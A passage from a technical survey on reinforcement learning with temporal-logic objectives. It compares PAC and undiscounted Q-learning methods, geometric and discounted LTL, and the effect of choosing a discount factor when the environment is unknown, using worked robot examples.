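To see why this works, suppose each round returns one of the finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. If the average rewards of two policies differ by d, their discounted values differ by roughly d/(1 − γ_k) = dk when k is large. This difference eventually exceeds the tolerance of 1/k, so every successful round beyond some point returns a policy with the best average reward. The failure probabilities 1/k² have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and the learner outputs only optimal policies from some round on. Palasamudram and colleagues say only that the method's values converge, but the theorem in the 2024 paper includes this stronger result.

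It can take a very long time for γ_k to become large enough. In the four-state environment with p1 = 0.9 and q = 0.001, γ_k does not pass the critical discount factor of 0.99989 until around round 9,000. Before then, the wrong action is optimal in the discounted problems. By the Q-learning bound from the first section, that round alone would take on the order of 10²⁴ samples. The 2024 paper suggests reusing samples from earlier rounds, which would help in practice.

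### Guessing the smallest probability in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, learn reachability without any rewards. They start from the PAC method of Ashok and colleagues and replace the unknown p_min by a series of guesses. In stage k, the guess for p_min, the tolerance and the failure probability are all 2^(−k). Each stage has four steps:

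1. The learner simulates N_k runs. At each step it usually takes the action that looked best in the previous stage, and with a fixed probability μ it takes a random one. It stops a run at the goal or when it is confident, given the current guess, that the run is stuck in an end component.
2. It merges each end component of the observed model into a single state, so that upper bounds can't support each other inside it.
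3. It computes lower and upper bounds with the update rule above.
4. It outputs a deterministic memoryless policy that is best according to these bounds.

Early guesses of p_min may be too high, which may lead the learner to mistake a slow part of the environment for a dead end. Once 2^(−k) is below the true p_min, each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Once 2^(−k) is also below the gap between the best and next-best satisfaction probabilities of deterministic memoryless policies, a nearly optimal policy must be optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the learner outputs only optimal policies after some finite stage.

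In the four-state environment with p1 = 0.9 and q = 0.001, the smallest probability is 0.001 and the gap is 0.1. From stage 10 on, each stage outputs the right action with probability at least 99.9 percent. The learner can't know this, since both numbers depend on P. Palasamudram and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gap for rational transition probabilities,

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|),

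where D is the largest common denominator that the probabilities of any one action need. Here D is 1,000, and the bound guarantees optimal policies only from stage 184.

Each stage can also need a huge number of runs. The proof assumes that a single run includes the rarest transition with probability at least (μ · 2^(−k)/|A|)^|S|. For stage 10 of the four-state example with μ = 0.1, this lower bound is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore made practical adjustments to the algorithm in the program they tested.

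They ran it on nine standard benchmarks, ten times each, with a limit of 36 hours. The policies reached their final quality at a median of stage 2 and a mean of stage 2.3. The bounds took far longer, and on the dining philosophers benchmark they only began to converge around stage 16. The experimenters knew the right answer, so they could see that the early policies were optimal, but a user would have had only the bounds to go by. Some benchmarks are also easy. In one called zeroconf, the best probability of reaching the target is about 0.00002, so every policy is nearly optimal.

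### Q-learning without a discount factor

The staged method stores an estimate for every transition. Chang and Bansal avoid this with Quasar, a later algorithm that keeps only the usual Q-learning table and a count of visits. (They describe both earlier methods as reductions to average reward, but this is true only of the 2024 method.) The table entries are fixed at 1 for goal states and 0 for dead ends, and start at 0 everywhere else. After each step from s to s′ with action a, Quasar moves q(s, a) a little way towards

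max over a′ of q(s′, a′),

with no reward and no discount factor. An episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or a dead end, and random exploration ensures that the agent keeps trying every action.

As an earlier section showed, undiscounted Q-learning can go wrong when the agent has the option of staying where it is forever. Chang and Bansal exclude this by assuming that there are no end components outside the goals and dead ends. Every policy then finishes with probability 1. Let T(s) be the longest expected time to finish from state s under any policy. Since one step uses up one unit of this time,

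Σ P(s, a, s′) T(s′) ≤ T(s) − 1,

where the sum covers all s′ in which the episode continues. Suppose that the error of each table entry is at most c · T(s) for some number c. After an exact update, it is at most c · (T(s) − 1). Relative to T(s), the errors therefore shrink by at least the factor 1 − 1/T_max, where T_max is the largest T(s).

This factor plays the same part in the proof as γ in ordinary Q-learning, but it doesn't change the values the table converges to. In the four-state environment with q = 0.001, T_max is 1,001 and the factor is about 0.999. Chang and Bansal prove that, with suitable step sizes, the table converges to the true reachability probabilities with probability 1. From some point on, the policy that always takes the action with the highest entry is exactly optimal. The learner doesn't need to know T_max, but the guarantee depends on the assumption about end components.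 At q = 0, the waiting state is an end component, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Merging each end component into a single state would make any environment suitable, but this requires knowing where the end components are, which depends on the support of the transition probabilities. Chang and Bansal merged them before learning began in three of their nine benchmarks, and they name handling general environments as the most pressing next step.

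They tested two versions. The simple version updates the table after every step. The other, Quasar-BR, stores a whole episode, then applies the updates in reverse order, so a success at the end can affect the initial state immediately. They compared both with the staged method on the same nine benchmarks, using five random seeds and a limit of 36 hours. The results table shows how many samples each method needed to keep the error in the initial state's value below 0.01 on five of the benchmarks.

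| Benchmark | States | Best probability | Quasar-BR | Staged method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 27,766 | 1 | 7 | 930 million |
| firewire | 623 | 1 | 215 | not reached |
| pacman | 498 | 0.551 | 10,000 | not reached |
| csma | 1,038 | 0.5 | 10 million | not reached |

On firewire, where the goal is at least 76 steps away, the simple version still had an error of 1 after 280 million samples.

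Quasar-BR uses a step size of 1 on a first visit, so its first successful episode sets every entry along the path to 1. That is correct on the six benchmarks where the best probability is 1, but a lucky first episode would produce the same estimate if the true value were 0.5. On zeroconf, the initial estimate of 0 is already within 0.01 of the truth. So only pacman and csma, where Quasar-BR needed 10,000 and 10 million samples, test how well it estimates a probability that isn't close to 0 or 1. The comparison also measures the staged method by the midpoint of its bounds, although its policies become optimal long before the bounds close. From those bounds, a user can see how wrong the current value could still be, provided the guess for p_min is low enough, while Quasar gives an estimate without error bounds.

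## What changes if the task itself is discounted?

A designer can also keep temporal logic but change what its formulas mean, so that events in the far future count for less. An algorithm can learn such tasks with a PAC guarantee, and some of them have an exact translation into discounted reward that works for all dynamics P. But each of these tasks has a parameter that sets a time scale, and the best policy for the discounted task is also best for the undiscounted one only if that time scale is long enough for the environment.

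### Operators with a random time limit

In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each temporal operator has a clock that runs out with probability μ at every step. With μ = 0.01, the clock lasts 100 steps on average. F_μ goal means the agent reaches the goal before the clock runs out, and G_μ safe means it stays safe until then. A run that first reaches the goal at step k satisfies F_μ goal with probability (1 − μ)^k. A run that first becomes unsafe at step k satisfies G_μ safe with probability 1 − (1 − μ)^k.

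Littman and colleagues turn each formula into a small MDP in which the clocks are random transitions. They combine it with the environment and give a reward of 1 when the formula comes true. Each clock has the same chance of running out at every step, so the construction doesn't need to count steps, which a fixed deadline would require.

They argue that this makes specifications independent of the environment. Their example is the task ¬bad U goal from the first section, where no single penalty for collisions works for every slip probability p. The geometric version, ¬bad U_μ goal, fails as soon as the agent enters a bad state, so it favours the right action, a2, for every p below 1.

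However, both actions in this example need the same number of steps to reach the goal, so discounting favours neither. In the four-state environment for F goal, discounting does favour one action. F_μ goal ranks the two actions exactly as the plain arrival reward with γ = 1 − μ does, so the agent wrongly chooses a1 when the wait after a2 is long. The designer never has to adjust the geometric formula to preserve its meaning, but it means something different from F goal.

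The clock also makes the task less sensitive to errors in P. If an agent leaves the safe states with probability ε at each step, the probability of G_μ safe doesn't jump at ε = 0, as that of G safe does. It is

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)ε).

With μ = 0.01, this value is 0.9999 when ε is one in a million and about 0.5 when ε is 0.01. A learner that overlooks a very rare accident therefore makes only a small error.

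### Degrees of satisfaction

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, had already introduced a logic that measures how well a system satisfies a specification. Each formula has a value between 0 and 1, which is smaller the longer the system takes to fulfil an "eventually". They proved that an algorithm can still check a given system against such formulas. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, adapted this logic to MDPs with unknown dynamics. In their version, every temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1:

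| Formula | Value of a run |
|---|---|
| a | 1 if a holds in the first state, otherwise 0 |
| ¬φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| X_λ φ | λ times the value of φ from the next step on |
| F_λ φ | the highest value, over all steps i, of λ^i times the value of φ from step i on |
| G_λ φ | 1 minus the value of F_λ ¬φ |

The value of a policy is the expected value of its runs. A run that first reaches the goal at step k has value λ^k for F_λ goal, and a run that first becomes unsafe at step k has value 1 − λ^k for G_λ safe. Geometric LTL gives the same values when λ = 1 − μ.

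The two logics differ when one operator contains another. Alur and colleagues criticise geometric LTL because its meaning is unclear in this case. The patrol task G F gate shows what can go wrong. Let the robot start at the gate, with μ = 0.01 for both operators in geometric LTL and λ = 0.99 for both in discounted LTL. The rules of the two logics then give these values:

| Behaviour | Plain | Geometric | Discounted |
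|---|---|---|---|
| stays at the gate forever | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| returns at every tenth step | 1 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| leaves and never returns | 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The geometric formula gives a regular patrol almost the same value as no patrol at all. At every step away from the gate, the clock for "eventually" can run out, and the task then fails. A visit restarts this clock, but that has no effect because the clock is as likely to run out at the next step as it was before. The value therefore depends on how much time the robot spends at the gate, and hardly on whether it keeps coming back. The robot would choose a gamble with even chances of staying at the gate forever or never returning (0.75) over a certain visit at every tenth step (0.53). The discounted formula measures the time until the next visit, so it correctly values the patrol (0.91) above the gamble (about 0.51).

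Discounted formulas can also have surprising optimal policies. In plain LTL, G p ∧ F ¬p is a contradiction, since p cannot both hold forever and fail at some point. Alur and colleagues show that in discounted LTL, the corresponding formula G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p has the value min(1 − λ^k, λ^k) on a run where p first fails at step k. With λ = 0.99, this value peaks at about 0.5 when k = 69, so the best policy keeps p true for 69 steps and then makes it false.

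### An exact reward machine when all discount factors are equal

Alur and colleagues prove that if every operator in a formula has the same λ, there is a reward machine whose discounted reward, with γ = λ, equals the formula's value on every run. The machine depends only on the formula, so its optimal policies are also optimal for the formula under all dynamics P.

The machine is built piece by piece, with all rewards between 0 and 1 − λ. The machine for a single proposition gives 1 − λ at every step if the proposition holds at the start, for a discounted total of 1, and 0 at every step otherwise. The machine for ¬φ replaces each reward c from the machine for φ with 1 − λ − c. The machine for X_λ φ waits one step, then starts the machine for φ.

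For φ ∨ ψ, the total reward must equal the larger of the values of φ and ψ, but which is larger isn't known at the start. The combined machine therefore runs the machines for φ and ψ side by side and records the difference between their totals so far. At first, it gives just enough reward to keep its own total equal to the larger of the two. After n steps, the remaining rewards can add at most λ^n to either machine's total. Once the difference is at least that large, the machine with the smaller total can no longer end up with the larger one, so the combined machine gives the same rewards as the other machine from then on.

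"Eventually" is an infinite disjunction, since F_λ φ means φ ∨ X_λ φ ∨ X_λ X_λ φ and so on. The machine for F_λ φ starts a new copy of the machine for φ at each step and drops every copy that can no longer have the highest value. Alur and colleagues prove that this machine still needs only finitely many states. For F_λ goal, the reward is 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 − λ at every step afterwards.

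Apart from a constant factor, this is one of the rewards that failed for F goal in the section on reachability. It is exact here because the task has changed.

### Unequal discount factors

Different operators may need different time scales. Under F_λ1 G_λ2 upright, a pendulum that stays up for m steps starting at step n has a value of at least λ1^n (1 − λ2^m), and more if another stretch scores higher. A smaller λ1 makes it more urgent to swing the pendulum up, and a larger λ2 makes it more important to keep it up for a long time.

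But Alur and colleagues prove that with unequal factors there may be no optimal policy with finite memory. In their example, the agent first waits for a random number of steps k in a state that it can't leave at will. It then enters a state labelled p1, where it can stay for as many steps m as it likes before moving on to a state labelled p2 for good. The formula is F_λ1 G_λ2 p1 ∧ F_λ2 p2 with λ1 < λ2, and the value of the run is the smaller of

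λ1^k (1 − λ2^m) and λ2^(k+m).

The first number grows with m and the second shrinks, so the best m is where they are about equal. With λ1 = 0.9 and λ2 = 0.99, the best m is about 69 for k = 0, 127 for k = 10 and 475 for k = 50. The agent has to remember how long it waited, and since k has no upper limit, no finite memory is enough.

No reward machine can translate this formula, because any reward machine with discounted reward has an optimal policy with finite memory, and no finite-memory policy is optimal for the formula.

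A PAC guarantee is still possible, because it only requires nearly optimal policies. Alur and colleagues choose a number of steps T such that events after step T change the value by at most ε. If λ_max is the largest discount factor in the formula, T = log ε / log λ_max is enough. They then add the history of labels to the state, give the whole reward after T steps, and apply an existing PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length. For λ_max = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, T is 459. Even with a single proposition, there are 2⁴⁵⁹ label histories of that length, so learning is possible in principle but this method is impractical. Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that geometric LTL also has a PAC algorithm.

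### When the plain and discounted formulas disagree

Suppose a robot must deliver a sample to a laboratory. The short route takes 10 steps, but the robot gets stuck forever with probability 0.05. The long route takes 60 steps and always succeeds.

| Formula | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| F delivered | 0.95 | 1 |
| F_λ delivered, λ = 0.99 | 0.859 | 0.547 |
| F_λ delivered, λ = 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.942 |

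The plain formula favours the long route, while the discounted formula with λ = 0.99 favours the short one. Which route a user would want depends on the sample. If the sample is blood that spoils with probability 0.01 at each step, the discounted value is exactly the probability that a usable sample arrives. The short route is then clearly better, and the plain formula describes the task poorly. If the sample is a rock that doesn't spoil and can't be replaced, the user would want the long route.

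Discounting is harder to justify for safety. In the safety example from the section on reachability, the discounted formula with λ = 0.99 ranks a2 above a1. Action a2 is certain to cause an accident eventually, after about a thousand steps on average, while a1 is safe forever with probability 1/2. A user would agree with this ranking if the machine had a 1 percent chance of being retired at each step, since it would probably be retired before the accident. For a machine that has to run for years, the user would want the undiscounted formula or a λ much closer to 1.

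In the delivery example, the two formulas agree once λ is above about 0.99897. If the long route took 600 steps, λ would have to be above 0.99991. For F goal in the four-state environment, the threshold for λ is the same as the one in the section on the critical discount factor.

No choice of formula avoids this dependence. Under any geometric or discounted formula, events after a large number of steps hardly matter, so the value of a fixed policy changes continuously with P. The impossibility proof for non-finitary formulas requires only this continuity. For each non-finitary formula, every discounted formula the designer might substitute leads to the wrong policy under some dynamics.

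Setting λ very close to 1 as a precaution slows learning. At λ = 0.9999, the T in the PAC algorithm rises from 459 to about 46,000 steps. But λ can have a meaning of its own, which is an advantage over tuning γ in a reward. A user who knows how quickly samples spoil can set λ without knowing anything about the routes. If the user only wants the sample to arrive eventually, there is no such fact to base λ on.

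### Discounting only the accepting steps

For users who don't care about speed, *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) proposes not discounting waiting time. This is in effect the biased discount from the section on discount factors, under which a run that visits accepting states n times earns (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

Their contribution is an explicit bound on the loss. Let π_γ be an optimal policy for this reward, and let O_π be the average number of visits to accepting states on those runs of a policy π that fail the task. Then

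best satisfaction probability − satisfaction probability of π_γ ≤ 2 · log(1/γ) · sup O_π,

where log is the natural logarithm and the supremum (sup) covers all policies.

To see why, multiply all rewards by 1 − γ. A successful run is then worth 1, and a failed run with n visits is worth 1 − γⁿ, which is at most n · log(1/γ). The value of a policy is therefore at least its satisfaction probability and exceeds it by at most log(1/γ) · O_π. A policy with the highest value can fall short of the best satisfaction probability only by this excess. (This argument gives the bound even without the factor 2.)

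For F goal, a run that fails never visits an accepting state, so O_π is 0 and every γ gives the right policy. The delivery robot would take the long route however long it was. For a patrol robot that stands at the gate and breaks down with probability 0.001 at each step, O_π is 1,000. At γ = 0.99, the bound is about 20, which is too large to constrain a probability. To bring the bound down to 0.05, γ has to be about 0.999975.

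The guarantee is explicit, but O_π depends on P. Voloshin and colleagues show that in a finite environment, the supremum over deterministic policies is finite, so the loss goes to zero as γ approaches 1. With infinitely many policies, the supremum can be infinite, because there may be no limit on how many visits a policy can make before it fails.

Eventual discounting also lacks a PAC guarantee. Its value for F goal is the satisfaction probability times a constant, so a PAC algorithm for eventual discounting would also give one for satisfying F goal, and none exists. Yang and colleagues prove that the reward of Bozkurt and colleagues has a PAC algorithm when both of its discount factors are fixed below 1. They write that the same approach works for the random exit of Hahn and colleagues, but this can't be true of the undiscounted version, whose value for F goal is exactly the satisfaction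 probability.

In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) train one agent to carry out many different formulas. They describe eventual discounting as the way to maximise satisfaction probability, but object that it gives the same value to all policies that eventually reach a goal, however slow they are. Their agent instead receives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state, discounted at every step, and they accept that it may succeed slightly less often.

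The loss isn't always slight, because more frequent visits earn more of this reward, as they did for the patrol robot in the section on discount factors. In an example that both papers use, action a leads to a loop with an accepting state at every second step. Action b leads with probability α to a loop that is accepting at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Jackermeier and Abate set α = 0.99, so wrongly choosing b lowers the agent's chance of success by only one percentage point. But when γ is close to 1, the agent chooses b for any α noticeably above 1/2, and can then fail almost half the time.

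Discounted LTL avoids this error. If the task is to return to an accepting state infinitely often, the formula G_λ F_λ accepting has value λ under a and αλ under b, so the agent chooses a for every α below 1.

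## How should a task be specified when the environment is unknown?

A designer should state the task separately from any assumption about how long it takes. A discounted reward for an open-ended task combines the two, because its discount factor is right only if success comes soon enough, and how soon depends on the environment.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels to the third floor of an office building and makes one decision per second. It can drive up an outdoor ramp in 20 steps, but with probability 0.02 it tips over and the parcel never arrives. Or it can wait for the lift, which comes with probability q at each step and then takes the robot up safely in 20 steps. The task is F delivered ("eventually delivered"), so the lift is the right choice for every positive q.

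The designer gives a reward of 1 on delivery, sets γ = 0.999, and tests the robot in a building where the average wait for the lift is 10 seconds. The robot learns to take the lift. The company then uses the same reward in a building where the average wait is 100 seconds, and retrains the robot from scratch. The values of the two routes are below, omitting the factor 0.999²⁰ for the journey itself, which both share.

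| Building | Average wait | Value of ramp | Value of lift | Choice | Failed deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 10 s | 0.980 | 0.990 | lift | none |
| slow | 100 s | 0.980 | 0.909 | ramp | 1 in 50 |

In the slow building, the robot tips over in one delivery out of fifty, although the task is the same and a safe route exists.

### A hidden exchange rate between time and risk

If the ramp fails with probability r and the average wait for the lift is w steps, the robot takes the lift only if

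w < γ/(1 − γ) · r/(1 − r).

For γ = 0.999 and r = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 20, so the robot will wait up to about 20 seconds to avoid a 2 percent risk of losing the parcel. The designer never chose this limit, and the tests could not reveal it. In the fast building, the robot takes the lift for any γ above about 0.998, so 0.999 and 0.9999 lead to the same behaviour. In the slow building, it takes the lift only if γ is above about 0.9998.

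The exchange rate also depends on the length of a step. If a software update lets the robot make ten decisions per second instead of one, the average wait in the fast building is still 10 seconds, but this is now 100 steps. With γ = 0.999, the robot switches to the ramp, even though nothing in the building has changed. To restore the old behaviour, the designer would have to raise γ to about 0.9999, whereas the formula F delivered would not need to change.

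### Does every real task have a deadline?

A designer may accept a reward that ignores very late successes, since no user waits forever. If there is a real deadline, though, the designer should state it, because tasks with a deadline have an exact discounted reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues similarly write that specifications with a fixed horizon are often sufficient in practice, and consider them suitable for reaching one or more targets and for staying safe for a limited time. Their overview for *Communications of the ACM* also covers both the theoretical limits and practical solutions.

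But a discount factor is a poor substitute for a deadline. Setting γ = 0.999 is equivalent to cancelling the delivery with probability 0.001 at each step, which gives the robot 1,000 seconds on average. In the slow building, the delivery then has a 9 percent chance of being cancelled while the robot waits for the lift, so discounting favors the ramp. With a fixed deadline of 1,000 seconds, the robot would take the lift, because it would then deliver on time with probability 0.99995. The ramp is the better choice only if the deadline is shorter than about 410 seconds.

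Other tasks have no deadline short enough to be useful. Jothimurugan and colleagues mention that a finite horizon cannot capture the task of repeatedly monitoring an area. A designer could use the robot's service life as the horizon, but ten years at one step per second is about 315 million steps. The exact reward for "stay safe for ten years" comes only at the end, so a physical robot would have to operate for ten years before receiving its first reward.

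Late rewards also cause problems over much shorter periods. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that a warehouse robot rewarded only on reaching its destination may have to explore for a long time before it earns anything, and that the problem gets worse for more complex tasks. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way to guide the agent, but rewards chosen by hand can again change which policy is best.

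### Is a discount factor close to 1 good enough?

For reachability, a simple bound shows what "close" means. Let the agent receive 1 on arrival at the goal, and let D be the average number of steps that some optimal policy needs on the runs that reach it. A success at step k is worth γ^k, which is at least 1 − (1 − γ)k. If the optimal policy succeeds with probability V, its discounted value is therefore at least V − (1 − γ)D. A policy that maximises the reward has at least this value, and it succeeds with at least the same probability, because no success is worth more than 1. So

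loss in satisfaction probability ≤ (1 − γ)D.

A designer who accepts a loss of ε can therefore use γ = 1 − ε/D. At γ = 0.999, the bound keeps the loss below one percentage point only if D is at most 10 steps. So the objection is correct for a designer who knows how long success takes. But D depends on the environment, and without an upper limit on D, no γ is close enough to 1, as the section on reachability showed.

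Safety tasks need a different assumption from reachability tasks. Suppose the agent receives 1 − γ for every step before its first accident. By the argument behind the bound of Voloshin and colleagues in the previous section, the loss is then at most (1 − γ) times the average number of steps before an accident under the policy the agent chooses, counting accident-free runs as zero. The designer therefore has to know that every bad policy the agent might choose has its accidents early, whereas for reachability they have to know that one good policy is fast. The bound is weakest for machines that rarely fail, such as one that runs for a year before an accident.

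### Can the designer retune the reward?

The designer could also measure how long the lift takes in the new building and adjust γ, which works well for ordinary delays. A hundred calls are enough to estimate an average wait of 100 seconds to within about 10 seconds, and γ = 0.9999 would make the robot take the lift for any average wait up to about 204 seconds.

For rare events, retuning only moves the difficulty from the learner to the designer. If the lift hasn't come in 1,000 seconds, the designer can't tell whether it is out of order or just very slow. The designer has the same samples as the learner, so the two together are another learning algorithm, and they can't have a PAC guarantee either.

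Retuning also requires a way to tell that the old reward was wrong. In the slow building, the robot maximised its reward perfectly, so someone who knew only the reward would have found no fault with the robot's behaviour. The designer can call the ramp a mistake only by comparing that behaviour with the original task, as stated by the formula F delivered. The designer is then using the formula as the specification and the reward as a tool for meeting it.

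The algorithm in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* shows how much can be built into a reward tuned to a known environment. Its inputs are the environment's transition probabilities, the discount factor, and a set of acceptable policies. It computes discounted state-visit frequencies for each acceptable policy and for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses a linear program to search for state rewards that make all acceptable policies equally good and all others worse. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and either finds a memoryless reward that expresses the task or shows that none exists.

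The paper tests the method on a small grid with a goal cell and a fire cell, where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.35. Next to the fire, both acceptable policies choose the safe direction and rely on slips to make progress. Q-learning quickly found one of these policies with the computed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The paper attributes the speed to the knowledge contained in the list of acceptable policies, but a designer who can supply that list has already solved the task.

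The same algorithm can search for a single reward that works in every environment on a finite list of known environments. For LTL tasks, such a list removes the difficulty of choosing γ. In Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors, each environment has a threshold above which γ is correct, so a value above the largest threshold is correct for the whole list. In the robot example, γ = 0.9998 works for both buildings.

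### What the designer can write down instead

Yang and colleagues sort the available approaches by which requirement of a PAC guarantee they relax. A finitary objective restricts the formulas, and knowledge about the environment restricts the dynamics. A best-effort algorithm returns whatever tolerance ε it has reached when its time runs out, which may be a useless 1. A language that merely resembles LTL changes what the formulas mean. From the designer's point of view, the main options are:

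| Choice | What the designer has to know | What the learner can guarantee | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a deadline | when a success comes too late to matter | a nearly optimal policy after a computable number of samples | successes after the deadline |
| State a bound on the dynamics | for example, the smallest non-zero transition probability | the same, if the bound is true | any guarantee if the bound is false |
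| Keep the formula and let the learner adapt | nothing about the probabilities | optimal policies eventually | knowing when the learner has got there |
| Accept a time preference | how much value each step of delay destroys | a nearly optimal policy for the discounted task | some reliability, if a riskier option is faster |

The designer can set deadlines and time preferences without knowing the environment, because they describe what the user wants. A bound on the dynamics is a claim about the environment and may be false. The discount factor γ in an ordinary reward may represent either the user's preferences or an assumption about the dynamics, and a reader can't tell which from its value alone.

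For parcels that can arrive at any time, the designer should keep the specification F delivered. Suppose the building's maintenance company guarantees an average wait of at most 200 seconds. With the ride, D is at most 220, and γ = 0.99996 keeps the loss below one percentage point. The designer should write down the 200 seconds as well as γ, because the building's staff can check lift waits with a stopwatch but can't check γ on its own.

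Letting the learner adapt is the safest choice if the designer has no reliable information about time, but someone still has to decide when to deploy the robot. A best-effort algorithm with error bounds helps, since the designer can wait until the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. Yang and colleagues consider the lack of a guarantee after finitely many samples a serious drawback for applications such as traffic control and autonomous vehicles.

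*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) is a recent benchmark that keeps the task separate from the reward. It provides 19 variants of navigation and manipulation environments, and the task is always an LTL formula. The robots move very differently and include a point, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker. The environment returns the propositions that are true at each step. The default reward is zero, and users can add any reward that suits their learning method. This design is meant to avoid building in the assumptions of one method. Guo and colleagues compare five existing methods and write that it is still poorly understood how well such methods carry over to new formulas and environments.

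### How the result fits with other work on what rewards can express

Some tasks have no suitable reward even in a single, fully known environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives an example with two states and two actions in each, where the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. A memoryless reward that makes both of these policies optimal must make both actions optimal in each state, so the two policies that take the same action in both states are optimal too. The paper also proves that some tasks have no suitable reward under any discount factor.

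F goal fails for a different reason, which is that each environment has a correct reward for it but no reward is correct in all of them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* mostly sets this problem aside, since it treats the environment, including γ, as given and considers only deterministic memoryless policies and trajectories of a fixed length. LTL objectives for an unknown environment fit none of these assumptions. For example, an earlier section described a two-state environment in which every deterministic memoryless policy fails at "visit the petrol station exactly once". The paper mentions LTL as one of several notions of task more general than its own, and names unknown environments and history-dependent rewards as directions for future work.

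*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. The paper defines a goal without reference to the environment, as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. One policy is better than another if the distribution over its first n steps is preferable for all sufficiently large n.

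They prove that a memoryless reward expresses such a preference exactly when five axioms hold. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility, which require preferences to be complete, transitive, independent of irrelevant alternatives in a lottery, and continuous. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when the same transition t is added at the start of two histories. It must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, whatever the two histories are. The utility u of a history that starts with t and continues with h is then

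u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

Reachability (F goal) and safety (G safe) meet all the conditions of Bowling and colleagues. For F goal, let a history have utility 1 if it contains the goal and 0 otherwise. This fits the equation, with r = 1 and γ = 0 for a step at the goal, and r = 0 and γ = 1 for every other step. The resulting preference ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal and breaks ties in favour of faster ones. G safe works in the same way, with a reward of −1 for the first unsafe step. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Alur and colleagues, because that theorem requires every discount factor to be below 1, and here the factor is 1 until the goal or the first unsafe step.

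"Visit the petrol station exactly once" violates the fifth axiom. A history with one visit is better than a history with none, but adding a visit to the start of both reverses the order. Multiplying by a factor that is never negative can't reverse an order. Bowling and colleagues find that the two-state, two-action example violates the same axiom. Memory can repair such violations by letting the reward depend on what has already happened.

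The patrol task G F gate conflicts with a more basic assumption, that finite histories are enough to compare policies. Suppose a robot can visit the gate at any step. At the start, it can instead choose a gamble with an even chance of staying at the gate forever or never reaching it. A robot that never visits the gate is certain to fail, so from some step on, the gamble must be preferable to its history. Suppose the robot visits once after that step and then stays away. If it never returned, it would still fail, so at some later step the gamble must be preferable again. The robot then visits again, and so on.

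This robot visits the gate infinitely often, so it satisfies the formula with certainty and should rank above the gamble. But at infinitely many steps, the gamble is preferable to the robot's history so far. Therefore, no preference over finite histories can rank all policies by their probability of satisfying G F gate, even with unlimited memory. The limit-average translation from an earlier section is still correct, because it only has to identify the optimal policies and may rank the others wrongly.
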